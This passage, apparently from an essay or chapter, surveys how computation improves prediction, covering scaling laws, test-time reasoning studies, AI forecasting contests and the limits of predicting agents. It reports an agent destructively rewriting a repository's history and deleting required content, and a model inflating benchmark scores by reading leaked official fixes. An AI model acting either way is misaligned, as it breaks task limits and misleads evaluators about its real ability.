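where C is computing power, so each tenfold increase adds the same amount. Chess gives one reason for the logarithm. Each further move of lookahead multiplies the work, so the depth of search grows with the logarithm of the number of positions examined. Chaos gives a similar reason for weather forecasts. Suppose the starting error is proportional to the spacing of the model's grid and doubles every day. Halving the spacing in all three dimensions, and the time step with it, takes 16 times as much computing and gains one day.

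The estimate of half or more is based on historical records rather than an experiment. Weather services got better satellites in the same decades as faster computers, and chess programmers had better ideas, some of which helped only on fast machines. The share credited to computing power therefore depends on how one counts gains that required both faster computers and other improvements.

### The loss of language models

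Language models allow a cleaner test, because a developer can train many models of different sizes on similar text and compare their log loss. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI did this in 2020 and found that the loss fell roughly in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is the computing used in training. Under this law, doubling C reduces the loss by 3.4%, and a tenfold increase by 11%.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula with a floor:

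L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), D is the number of tokens of training text, and L is the loss per token, measured with natural logarithms. The model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which puts its loss 0.25 above the floor. Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text would take about a hundred times the computation and reduce the excess over the floor to 0.12, about half.

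In the earlier division of log loss, the floor corresponds to chance and missing information, and the other two terms correspond to the gap. The floor is an extrapolation. Researchers at Epoch AI refitted the formula to the same experiments in 2024 and estimated the floor at about 1.82, which would reduce Chinchilla's gap from 0.25 to 0.16. A predictor with unlimited computing power could get below the floor by decrypting any encrypted messages in the training text.

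### Paying for computation in advance

A traditional weather model solves the equations of the atmosphere for every forecast. A machine-learned model does most of its computation beforehand, during training, so each forecast takes little computation. Computer scientists call this amortisation. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, was trained on 39 years of past weather. Training took about four weeks on 32 chips, or 1.3 million chip-minutes, and the finished model produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip. GraphCast was more accurate than the main physical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on about 90% of 1,380 measures. In February 2025, the Centre began using its own machine-learned model for operational forecasts alongside the physical one.

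If training takes F units of computation and each forecast takes m, the average over N forecasts is F/N + m. A method that takes s units per forecast and needs no training uses more in total once

N > F/(s − m).

If a physical model took 1,000 chip-minutes per forecast, GraphCast would use less computing in total, including its training, after about 1,300 forecasts. This estimate leaves out the computing used to produce the training data, which came from a physical model fitted to decades of observations.

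An amortised predictor is fast because it reuses what it learned from its training cases, and for the same reason it can fail on new cases unlike them. In 2025 Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed the strongest hurricanes from a weather model's training data, and the model then underestimated such storms. A physical model can produce a strong hurricane without a past example of one.

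Predictors can combine computation during training with computation at the time of prediction. The Go program AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, used a trained network to suggest moves and a search to check them. Its developers rated the network alone at 3,055 Elo points and the network with search at 5,185. Every 400 points of difference multiplies the expected ratio of wins to losses by ten, so the search greatly improved play even after extensive training.

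### Gains from longer reasoning

Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses while it answers. A developer can increase it by having a language model write a longer chain of reasoning, drawing several complete answers and taking a vote, or searching over partial answers. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) warns against treating these methods as a single budget, because they fail in different ways. A mistake in one of several independent answers can't affect the others, but a mistake in a chain of reasoning can affect later steps because they build on what is already written.

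In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) measured how reasoning budgets affect performance on 820 original problems that require little specialist knowledge. They tested 11 models at several levels of reasoning, 35 combinations in all. They gave each combination an ability score, fitted so that the log-odds of doing well on a problem rise with ability. On a problem where the log-odds rise by one for each point of ability, an extra point raises a 50% chance of doing well to 73%.

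Moving from low to high reasoning raised the ability of Claude 4.6 Opus by 0.92 and that of GPT 5.4 by 0.62, as much as the difference between two distinct frontier models. Beyond that the returns were small. GPT 5.4 Pro gained only 0.012 from a further step up, well within the margin of error. The average gain also depended on the type of problem:

| Type of problem | Gain from low to medium | Gain from medium to high |
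|---|---|---|
| Spatial and intuitive | 0.42 | 0.12–0.13 |
| Quantitative | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Logical | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Satisfying constraints | 0.17 | 0.21 |

Problems that depended mainly on knowledge or retrieval gained the least. Reasoning tasks also benefited in other recent tests. On *PetriBench* (2026), which tests reasoning about systems whose state keeps changing, more effort consistently improved accuracy, with diminishing returns. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tests whether a model can locate a sequence in a long text. GPT 5.4 became more accurate at this as it wrote more tokens, but its accuracy stayed lower on the harder versions than on the basic one, however long it reasoned.

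### Questions that reasoning cannot answer

An agent that has never learned a stranger's birthday can't work it out by thinking longer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 models on three sets of factual questions without search. o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low, but its accuracy hardly changed. On questions that require combining several facts, GPT-5 gained 3 to 5 points from low to medium effort and nothing from medium to high. Only the two Gemini 2.5 models improved consistently, largely because the smallest token budgets had cut their reasoning off early.

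For several models, longer reasoning increased the number of wrong answers. On one set of questions, GPT-5 mini's share of wrong answers rose by more than 15 percentage points as its reasoning grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens. The main cause was that models declined to answer less often. Of the new wrong answers that the open model gpt-oss-20b gave at higher effort, 95% were to questions it had declined to answer at lower effort. Grok-3 mini gave fewer wrong answers after longer reasoning, but in 93% of the cases where an error disappeared, it had declined to answer.

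Zhao and colleagues explain the flat accuracy with the data processing inequality, which implies that reasoning can't add information about an arbitrary fact to what the model and the question already contain. This limits accuracy, but it doesn't show that a model reaches the limit with little reasoning. The measurements show that these models need very little reasoning to recall most of what they can.

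In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash which of four confidence levels scientists had given each of 300 statements from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Its accuracy did not rise steadily with more reasoning. It scored 41.7% without reasoning, 45.0% with a modest reasoning budget, 35.7% with 768 tokens and 41.7% with the maximum budget. People without expertise scored 36.2%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning makes models overconfident and less accurate. The accuracy figures alone are weak evidence for this, because each has a standard error of nearly 3 points, comparing the best and worst of several budgets exaggerates the difference between them, and the model was as accurate with the largest budget as without reasoning.

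With a search tool, the same model scored 88.3%, which suggests that missing information was the larger problem. The comparison may overstate the benefit of search, because the published reports print the confidence level after each statement and the model could have found the label itself instead of evidence for it.

*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) contains 85 questions about images that people answer far better than models do. Raising GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to its highest setting cost nearly a hundred times as much per question and improved accuracy only from 2.4% to 10.6%. Spending 31 times as much on Fable 5 brought no improvement. The models failed to extract the relevant details from the images, and more reasoning about the details they did extract could not make up for the missing ones. Because the images contain the answers, these errors are part of the gap in log loss, but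 longer reasoning did little to reduce it.

### Why a decline needs a special cause

Levelling off is easy to explain, but a fall in accuracy isn't. Let V(b) be the best average score that any procedure can achieve in b steps on some set of questions. With one more step, an agent can run the same procedure, keep its answer and ignore the extra step. Therefore

V(b + 1) ≥ V(b).

An ideal reasoner can change a right answer to a wrong one after a misleading calculation, but it can't do so more often than it corrects wrong answers. If average accuracy falls, the cause must be the procedure or the test conditions, such as a time limit that the extra steps use up.

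The clearest falls in accuracy come from experiments that forced models to continue reasoning. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tested three small open models, trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, on three sets of mathematics problems. Whenever a model produced the marker that ends its reasoning, the researchers replaced it with the word "Wait". In one case accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average length grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens. All the models showed a similar rise and fall.

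Their explanation is that extra reasoning spreads out the model's answers. Suppose the answers follow a bell curve with variance σ², and the reward for an answer follows another bell curve with variance τ², whose centre is a distance d from the first. The expected reward is

(1/√(2π(σ² + τ²))) × e^(−d²/(2(σ² + τ²))),

which is largest when σ² + τ² = d². If d = 3 and τ = 1, it is 0.010 for σ = 0.5, 0.081 for σ = 2.8 and 0.038 for σ = 10. A little spread helps the answers reach the reward, and too much scatters them past it. The answers of the smallest model did become more varied as it wrote more, which fits.

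A model that gets 87% of problems right instead of 82% is more useful, whatever the cause, so the explanation given by Ghosal and colleagues doesn't show that the early gains are an illusion, as they claim. Their formula also keeps the centre of the answers fixed, so it can't represent a model that finds and corrects a mistake. Their explanation could be tested by drawing many answers after very long reasoning and taking a majority vote. The vote would restore the lost accuracy if the reasoning had only added scatter around a correct majority, but not if the model had replaced right answers with wrong ones. Ghosal and colleagues found that several short, independent chains with a majority vote achieved up to 22% higher accuracy than one long chain with the same 16,000-token budget. This shows that the long chain was a poor use of the tokens, but either explanation could account for it.

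### Other proposed causes

*Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) reviews evidence that long chains of reasoning become repetitive, and that models sometimes reach the right answer and then change it. In both cases, the model fails to ignore useless steps. Everything a language model writes becomes part of its input, and nothing guarantees that it will ignore a bad paragraph.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that models also construct arguments for their first guess. In one example, gpt-oss-20b moved from a tentative date to near certainty by inventing supporting details. The researchers also report that the wrong answer first appears 45.7% of the way through the reasoning at low effort but 17.2% of the way through at high effort. These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because the high-effort reasoning was more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer appeared after about three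 times as many tokens.

Irrelevant material in the question may also explain why longer answers are sometimes less accurate. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) generated five answers to each question and sorted them by length. Without distracting passages, the longer answers were more accurate on two benchmarks and less accurate on two others. With distracting passages, they were less accurate on all four. Because the comparison is between answers to the same question, differences in difficulty between questions can't explain the result. But the models weren't forced to write more, and an error may have made the reasoning longer rather than the reverse. Forcing a length, as Ghosal and colleagues did, avoids this problem but makes the model produce text unlike what it was trained on.

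*GIM* reports a false decline in accuracy. At GPT 5.4's highest setting, 2.3% of attempts failed for technical reasons such as cut-off responses. If these count as wrong answers, the highest setting scores below the one beneath it. When Patel and colleagues treated them as missing instead, the highest setting scored higher. The failures would still affect a user with a deadline, but they are not evidence of worse reasoning.

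These results suggest that longer reasoning can reduce accuracy in some circumstances. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reported declines on tasks designed to cause them, but the same models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic however long they reasoned.

### Models of late 2026

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for eight newer models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. On 30 competition mathematics problems with ten attempts at each, seven of the eight did best, or tied for best, at the highest setting tested. GPT-5.6-terra rose from 7.3% with no reasoning to 89.7% at low effort and 97.0% at the highest setting. The exception, DeepSeek V4 Flash, fell from 97.3% to 95.3%, which is within the margin of error. The test showed no large declines like those seen in the small models of 2025,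 but it did not force the new models to continue reasoning after they stopped on their own.

The results were less consistent for agents, which use tools to work through a task over many steps. On 89 command-line tasks, GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 at high effort and 73 at extra high, and Kimi K3 fell from 72 to 65. At the higher setting, GPT-5.6-sol lost eight tasks and gained five. If losses and gains were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur 58% of the time. Each agent attempted each task only once, and when Sun and colleagues repeated runs on another benchmark, reversals occurred about as often as chance would predict.

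Some failures have an identifiable cause. At maximum effort, GLM-5.2 rewrote a code repository's history and deleted something the task required it to preserve, while a run at lower effort passed. The argument that extra steps can be ignored doesn't apply to steps that change the outside world. Scoring can also penalise effort. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, a correct solution counts as a failure if it cost more than $5.

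Higher effort can also raise scores without improving reasoning. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, the repository's history sometimes contained the official fix. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort, and its success rate rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, it solved 59.1% of tasks at both settings. The sample is only 44 tasks, but the whole gain seems to have come from reading the official fix.

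A lower reasoning setting does not always mean less computation. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every setting, it averaged 21.5 model calls with reasoning off, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and running it with reasoning off cost 4.58 times as much. A study that plots accuracy against the reasoning setting may therefore put its computing budgets in the wrong order.

Sun and colleagues also tried starting at the lowest setting and moving to the highest only after an external check found the first answer wrong. This did at least as well as the highest setting alone for every model and benchmark. On the command-line tasks, Kimi K3's success rate rose from 73.0% to 84.3%. The model keeps its early successes, as an ideal reasoner would, but it also gets a second attempt and is told when it needs one. Most forecasts have no such check until the event happens.

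Extra attempts help less when nobody can tell which is best. *InfoOrgBench* (Ou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents sorted records into folders and subfolders. GPT-5.6 Terra used 12% more tokens at high effort than at medium, and its score changed by −1.0 points (95% interval −3.0 to 0.7). Taking a vote among three runs added 0.5 points, while using the answer key to choose the best run would have added 4.5. The agents tended to repeat the same kind of error, such as grouping meeting notes by topic instead of by meeting, and a vote can't correct an error that most of the runs share.

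### Forecasts of real events

Questions about the future avoid one weakness of fixed benchmarks, because no model can have seen the answers in training. In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters still outperformed AI systems, and projected that models given a standard prompt would overtake them by mid-2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, its continually updated set of questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that parity here means the two groups are statistically indistinguishable, which does not show that they are equally accurate.

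On September 5th an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AI systems came second and fifth in a field of hundreds. Luck affects who finishes first, but it is less likely to explain three of the top five places. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, nevertheless compares such tournaments to exhibition matches because they are not strict head-to-head tests.

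When Ezra Karger and colleagues introduced ForecastBench in 2024, they found that models trained with more computation tended to have better Brier scores. The Hindustan Times article likewise attributes much of this progress to larger models. But larger models are usually newer, so they also have more recent training data and better training methods. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the progress is due to computing power.

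Most of the best forecasting systems are ordinary language models inside a program that guides their research. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a system from the company FutureSearch that was asked whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three subordinate agents and read 16 websites, and after five minutes it gave a probability of 7%. Each further step in such a system brings in more evidence, so computing and information increase together. Another company, Mantic, supplies its system with data that general models can't easily reach. A second essay on the same blog, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts general models about six months behind the specialised ones, which gives a rough idea of how much the guided research, added computing and extra data together improve accuracy.

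Some developers also combine models from different companies. If n forecasts each have an error with variance v, and any two errors have correlation r, the error of their average has variance

v × (r + (1 − r)/n).

Averaging five forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 reduces the variance of the error by 32%, and adding more forecasts cannot reduce it by more than 40%. If the correlation is 0.2, averaging five forecasts reduces the variance by 64%. For the same extra computation, combining different models therefore helps more than running one model repeatedly, if the different models make less similar mistakes.

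A controlled test would give one model the same collection of articles, frozen on a date after its training data end, and vary only the length of its reasoning. Keeping the length fixed and adding articles would measure the value of information. Forecasting companies can already rerun their systems on snapshots of past data, which is impossible with human forecasters who remember the outcome. None of the contest results comes from such a test, so they show how accurate complete systems have become but not how much of the improvement came from computation.

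The contests also consist mostly of questions about what will happen, not what would happen if someone acted differently. About a year before *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts consulted for the essay expected the systems to improve gradually but thought they were still worse at such questions than the best human forecasters.

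## Predicting an agent that computes as much as the predictor, or more

A forecaster who has a chess program's complete code and the exact board position may still not know the program's next move, because the program will spend millions of steps choosing it and the forecaster may have time for only a few thousand. If the program makes no random choices, the forecaster lacks only the computing power to work out the move.

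### Running the target's program

A predictor can simulate a target by running the target's program on the input it expects the target to receive. A simulation that reproduces every step takes at least as many steps as the target does, and usually more, because the predictor's machine has to translate each step into its own instructions. If both machines are equally fast and start at the same moment, the simulation can't finish before the target acts, so the predictor needs a faster machine or a head start.

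Simulating the target once is enough only if the target is deterministic and the predictor knows its input. If the target might face any of 20 positions, the predictor needs 20 runs. If the target makes random choices, estimating the probability of an action to within about 0.05 takes around a hundred runs. To forecast several actions ahead, the predictor also has to simulate how the surroundings respond to each action.

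The results of some programs can be predicted in fewer steps than the programs take. *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay by the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the example of a coin that starts on heads and turns over every minute. Anyone can say what it will show after a hundred minutes without imagining a hundred turns. Similarly, a program that adds the numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one at a time takes about a million steps, while the formula n(n + 1)/2 takes three.

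### Programs without a shortcut

In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that for some programs, no much faster program gives the same answers. Later work sharpened their result, now called the time hierarchy theorem. It implies, for example, that a program can answer some yes-or-no question about any input of n symbols in about n³ steps, but no program that takes n² steps can answer it correctly for every input. For inputs of 1,000 symbols, that is a billion steps compared with a million.

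The proof constructs a target, D, that no program can always predict correctly in n² steps, where n is the length of the input. D reads an input that consists of a program's code followed by filler symbols, and runs that program on the same input for up to about n³ steps. If the program answers 0 or 1, D gives the other answer. If the program has not finished, or the code is meaningless, D answers 0. Suppose a program P always predicts D correctly in n² steps. If the input is P's code followed by enough filler, D has time to run P to the end and answers the opposite of what P predicted, so P is wrong on that input. Putnam's argument against computable predictors uses the same inversion, without the time limit.

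The theorem is a worst-case result, showing that every fast predictor of D fails on some inputs. The inputs given in the proof contain the predictor's own code. On other inputs, the predictor may do very well. For example, most random strings are not working programs, and a predictor can be right about D on all of those by answering 0. The theorem also does not apply to every slow program, because most, such as chess programs, are not designed to contradict their predictors as D is.

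Other targets are probably hard to predict on almost every input. Suppose a target applies a good scrambling function to its input a million times and chooses according to the last bit of the result. A predictor would apparently have to compute the same million rounds, although nobody has proved this. Real agents seldom choose this way. When they think, they mostly check and refine options that looked reasonable after a little thought, so a predictor can often guess their choice by doing only the early part of the thinking.

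### Two steps short of the target

Suppose a target has ten options at each step and looks six steps ahead, so it examines a million positions. The predictor knows the target's program but can examine only ten thousand positions, enough for four steps. It runs the target's search to that depth and predicts that the target will choose the option that comes out best. The prediction is right unless searching the last two steps would change the target's choice.

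The rates in the first column below are illustrative assumptions. The log loss is for a predictor that knows the rate and divides the remaining probability equally among the other nine options.

| Assumed share of positions where the last two steps change the choice | Accuracy | Log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 0.44 |
| 20% | 80% | 1.36 |
| 50% | 50% | 2.58 |
| Random guess among ten options | 10% | 3.32 |

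A predictor with 1% of the target's computing budget could therefore be right nearly every time or only half the time, because its accuracy does not depend on the size of the budget alone.

The predictor can also learn which of its forecasts to trust. Suppose that its three-step and four-step searches agree in 80% of positions, and that the last two steps change the choice in 10% of those positions and 60% of the others (again, assumed rates). The choice still changes in 20% of positions overall, so accuracy is still 80%, but the predictor can reduce its average log loss from 1.36 bits to 1.20 by being more confident when the two searches agree. The three-step search examines only a thousand positions, and a predictor that deepens its search gradually has already done it.

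A predictor's accuracy rises slowly as it computes more. Suppose each further step changes the choice in 10% of positions, independently of the other steps. A predictor one step behind the target is then right 90% of the time, and one two steps behind is right slightly more than 81% of the time. Gaining those roughly nine points takes ten times as much computing. This resembles the logarithmic gains in chess and weather forecasting, and it happens for the same reason.

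### A target that defies the forecast

The target in this example could run the predictor itself, which would add only about 1% to its computation, and then choose a different option from the one forecast. If it did so, the predictor would be wrong every time.

To simulate a predictor that takes T steps, the target needs the predictor's code and input, and a budget of more than T steps. With a smaller budget, the target can't finish the simulation and has to choose in some other way. The predictor can then simulate the target and predict its choice, provided its own budget exceeds the target's by enough to cover the overhead of simulation. So the agent with the larger budget wins. If each tries to simulate the other in full, neither simulation ends, and theories of mutual prediction start from this problem.

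An agent that sees a prediction about itself needs very little computing power to make it wrong. *Embedded World-Models*, part of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Embedded Agency* series, gives the example of a mapmaker who has to draw the final route of a road that is still under construction. The construction team will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong. Keeping the map secret would solve the problem, unless the team could work out what the mapmaker was going to draw.

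A predictor can limit its loss against a target that reacts to the forecast by giving probabilities. If there are two options and the target always takes the one forecast as less likely, or a fixed one when the forecast is 0.5, the lowest possible log loss is one bit, which a forecast of 0.5 achieves. If the target's reaction changes smoothly with the forecast, the predictor can publish a forecast that stays accurate after the target reads it. For example, a target might cooperate with probability 0.9 − 0.5q after reading a forecast that it will cooperate with probability q. A forecast of 0.8 lowers the actual probability to 0.5, but a forecast of 0.6 is a fixed point, because the target then cooperates with probability 0.6. The logical induction algorithm finds its prices by a similar search for a fixed point.

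### Why an agent cannot hold a complete model of its world

An agent is part of its own world. MIRI points out that a fully detailed model of that world would have to include a fully detailed model of the agent, which would have to be as big as the agent itself.

Suppose an agent has 1,000 bits of memory and uses 600 of them to model the world. The model can be in 2^600 states, but the agent's memory can be in 2^1,000. On average, each state of the model has to represent 2^400 states of the agent's memory, and more once we include the world outside the agent.

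A short description can be complete if what it describes has a regular structure. A program can contain its own full source code, and MIRI allows that a small agent might know the true physics of its universe and how it began. The agent would then be limited by time instead of memory. To work out the present state of the world, it would have to simulate everything that has happened so far, including its own simulation, and the simulation could never reach the present.

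An agent that tries to predict its own decision has the same problem. If the decision takes t steps, an exact simulation of it needs at least t steps, which leaves none for the rest of the decision. The agent can only use a rougher model of itself, such as a record of what it chose in similar cases.

Giving an agent even a rough model of itself can change the behaviour that the model describes. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) trained four language models on records of their own measured behaviour. The training improved the models' predictions of the kind of behaviour in the records, but it also changed that behaviour, so the predictions partly described the models as they were before training.

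### Models that need less computing than the target

Economists and psychologists have long predicted people without simulating them. The Boltzmann model, which goes back to work by R. Duncan Luce in 1959, treats a target as an ideal chooser with added noise. If R(s, a) is the true value of action a in situation s, the probability of a is proportional to

e^(βR(s, a)).

This is Ortega and Braun's formula with a default policy that treats all actions alike, so a higher β again means fewer mistakes.

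The Boltzmann model accounts for how good an action is but not for how hard it is to find, as Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) point out in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*. In their example, an agent in a maze prefers an orange star to a blue one when both are easy to find. In a second maze, finding the orange star takes a harder search, and the agent goes to the blue one, even though the best route to the orange star is not any longer. The Boltzmann model predicts the same behaviour in both mazes. It would also predict that a chess beginner is as likely to find a checkmate in six moves as a checkmate in one, since both win.

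The Boltzmann model also needs the true values, and calculating them can take more computing than the target uses. This is not a problem when the predictor has far more computing power than the target. *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess* describes a model of human players that takes the value of each possible move from a strong chess program and adds a few numbers for the player's skill. The only other chess information it uses is how the program's valuation of each move changes as the calculation proceeds, which could reveal which good moves are hard to see.

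Jacob and colleagues replace the noise with a limit on thinking. They assume that the target uses an anytime algorithm and stops after b steps, where the predictor doesn't know b. The probability of an action is then an average over the possible budgets:

P(a | s) = Σ p(b) × P(a | s, b),

where p(b) is the probability that the target stops after b steps. Suppose the predictor thinks that a target is equally likely to look three or six steps ahead, and that it follows its own search 90% of the time. In a position with two options, the shorter search favours A and the longer one B. If the target plays B, the probability that it looks six steps ahead rises from 50% to 90%. Trying many budgets takes little extra computing, because a search that runs for 20 steps passes through the results of all the shorter searches on the way.

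They tested the method on mazes, on a game in which one player describes a colour and another has to pick it out of three, and on human chess. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, which in the colour game means identifying the speaker's colour from the description.

| Task | Best fixed budget tested | Alternative model | Inference budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 16 | 20 (Boltzmann) | 44 |
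| Colours, grouped by players' skill | 83.3 | 83.9 (Boltzmann) | 84.0 |
| Chess, grouped by players' rating | 43.6 | 43.8 (fitted exploration) | 44.2 |

The large gain in the mazes is weak evidence because Jacob and colleagues generated the agents from their own model. The alternatives were also easy to beat, since a random guess among four directions would be right 25% of the time. In the colour game, a budget is the number of rounds of reasoning about how the other player will interpret a word. When the researchers grouped the games by difficulty instead of skill, the inference budget model scored 82.7%, slightly below the Boltzmann model's 83.5%.

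In chess, inferring budgets improved accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over an earlier method that adjusts how widely the search explores. The inferred budgets were still sensible, since they were larger for stronger players, stronger opponents and slower games. A network that imitated human moves without any search was already right 42.1% of the time. So most of the accuracy in predicting human chess players came from learning what people usually play, and knowing how long they think added little.

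### Using oneself as the model

A predictor that makes decisions itself can work out what it would do when faced with the target's problem, and predict that the target will do the same. This requires no separate model of the target and takes about as much computation as making one decision of its own. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) mentions a system by Roberta Raileanu and colleagues in which an agent uses the same network to choose its own actions and to predict the other agent's.

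The essay *Vingean Agency* argues that the natural way to predict a smarter agent is to use one's own beliefs and ask what would serve the agent's goals. Suppose Bob thinks Alice knows everything he knows and perhaps more. He cannot name anything she is wrong about, so he has little reason to keep a separate account of her beliefs. If Alice wants cheese and turns left, Bob concludes that there is probably cheese on the left.

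The discussion under the essay raises a case where this fails. Alice covers a whiteboard with mathematics that Bob cannot read. He may be able to predict from her past habits that she will write more of it, but not from his own ideas about what she ought to do.

A predictor can combine several such models by Bayes' rule, and its total log loss is then at most log(1/w) above that of a model with prior weight w. With eight models of equal weight, its total loss is at most three bits above that of the best model, however many forecasts it makes. MIRI notes that this holds even if none of the models is true. But in that case the forecasts may not be calibrated, and the predictor's inferences about hidden quantities, such as a target's budget, may be badly wrong.

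### Expecting a win without foreseeing the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines watching Garry Kasparov play an ordinary grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart. He can predict a move only by looking for the best one he can find, so in any given position he would make the same forecast for either man. Yet he confidently expects Kasparov to win. Similarly, a passenger in an unfamiliar city cannot predict each turn a friend will take on the way to the airport but expects to arrive there.

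As an agent becomes more capable, an observer becomes less sure of its exact actions and more sure of their result. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, names this state of mind after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge had tried to write a story about a being of superhuman intelligence, and his editor told him that nobody could write it.

An observer can predict the result of a Deep Blue game much better than its moves. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves on each turn, and the observer gives each a probability of 5%. These forecasts are calibrated, but the log loss is 4.32 bits per turn, or 173 bits over 40 turns. If the same observer gives Deep Blue a 99% chance of winning and it wins, the loss is 0.014 bits. The observer can estimate the 99% from past results without analysing any positions.

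An observer's forecasts for each move of a chess game do not determine the observer's forecast for the result. Arbital shows this by imagining a player called RandomBlue that picks each move at random, using the probabilities the observer would give for Deep Blue's moves in that position. The observer's forecast on every turn is the same for both players, but the observer expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. The observer should also react differently to an unlikely move, which is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, probably means that Deep Blue found something better than the move the observer thought best. In that case, the observer should expect to do worse than before. An observer who could work out all the consequences of the move-by-move forecasts would have no conflict between them and the forecast for the game.

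Deep Blue's moves are hard to foresee because anyone who could always predict them could play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds the condition "without machine aid", because Deep Blue's programmers could always predict its moves by running a second copy. The argument only rules out predicting every move. A weak player can still foresee many of a champion's moves, such as recapturing a queen. In a game as simple as noughts and crosses, anyone can learn perfect play, so a more intelligent player can't find better moves.

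Readers of Yudkowsky's essay objected that a pinball also takes an unpredictable path to a predictable end. One reply was that the odds of each bounce are enough to work out where the ball will finish, whereas the odds of each of Kasparov's moves are not enough to forecast the result. A thermostat is a harder case, because someone who doesn't know the weather can't say when the heating will come on but can say that the room will stay at 20°C. A predictable result therefore requires a system that corrects whatever takes it off course and an observer who knows its goal, but the system need not be smarter than the observer.

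The agent being predicted must also be strong enough to overcome any opposition. When Kasparov plays an equally strong opponent, the result is as hard to predict as his moves. The forecast that he will win also leaves out how he will do it, which matters to anyone affected by an agent's methods as well as its results.

### What experiments have found

Chung and colleagues compared four kinds of agent in Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. MuZero and Thinker plan explicitly by trying out moves in a learned model of the game. DRC has no such model but behaves as if it plans, and IMPALA does not plan. The researchers trained networks on up to 50,000 observed moves to predict each agent's next five actions, and counted a prediction as correct only if all five actions were right.

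Accuracy in predicting MuZero rose from 40% to 87% when the predictor could also see the agent's current plan. If errors on the five actions were independent, accuracy per action would have risen from 83% to 97%. The predictor was still sometimes wrong because MuZero makes a new plan before every move. Seeing the internal activity of DRC and IMPALA helped only moderately. A predictor that can read an agent's plan gets the result of the agent's computing without repeating it, which avoids the main difficulty of simulation. However, the predictor needs access to the agent's internal workings, and the agent has to follow its plans.

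Chung and colleagues also made forecasts by simulating DRC and IMPALA in a learned model of the game. These forecasts were better than those from MuZero's and Thinker's plans, because the learned model was almost perfect. When they made the model worse, by shrinking it or adding randomness to the game, accuracy generally fell more for simulation than for plans. An agent running in a faulty simulation meets situations it never saw in training and may behave strangely. They did not simulate MuZero or Thinker, partly because a simulated planner has to plan again at every step. MuZero used 100 trial runs per move, so simulating five moves would have taken about 500.

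The experiment covers one game and four learning methods, and it does not vary how capable the agents are. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) comes closer to testing the effect of capability. Smolin and Wilder gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three tasks: deciding whether to test a patient for kidney disease, judging whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and predicting which of two conditions in a social science experiment would give the higher result. Each model answered 16 differently worded questions about every case. Some asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to take a bet.

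Smolin and Wilder used some of a model's answers to infer a single number for each case, which they treated as the model's degree of belief, and then used that number to predict the other answers. The predictions put cases in the right order 80–95% of the time for the most capable models, compared with 50% by chance, but were much less accurate for weaker models. The weaker models' decisions also depended on wording. A bet that gains two points if an event happens and loses one otherwise is worth taking if the event's probability is above one third, but weaker models often used a higher probability threshold when a decision was presented as a bet than when the same decision was worded differently. The strongest models showed little of this effect.

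More capable models were therefore easier to predict, but only for a predictor that had already seen some of their answers to the same case. The method predicts a model's decisions from its beliefs, but does not predict what it will believe about a new case. Those beliefs also vary from run to run. When Smolin and Wilder had two of the models reason about a case several times, the particular reasoning a model wrote explained about half the variation in the probabilities it then gave. The results cover only single decisions about yes-or-no questions.

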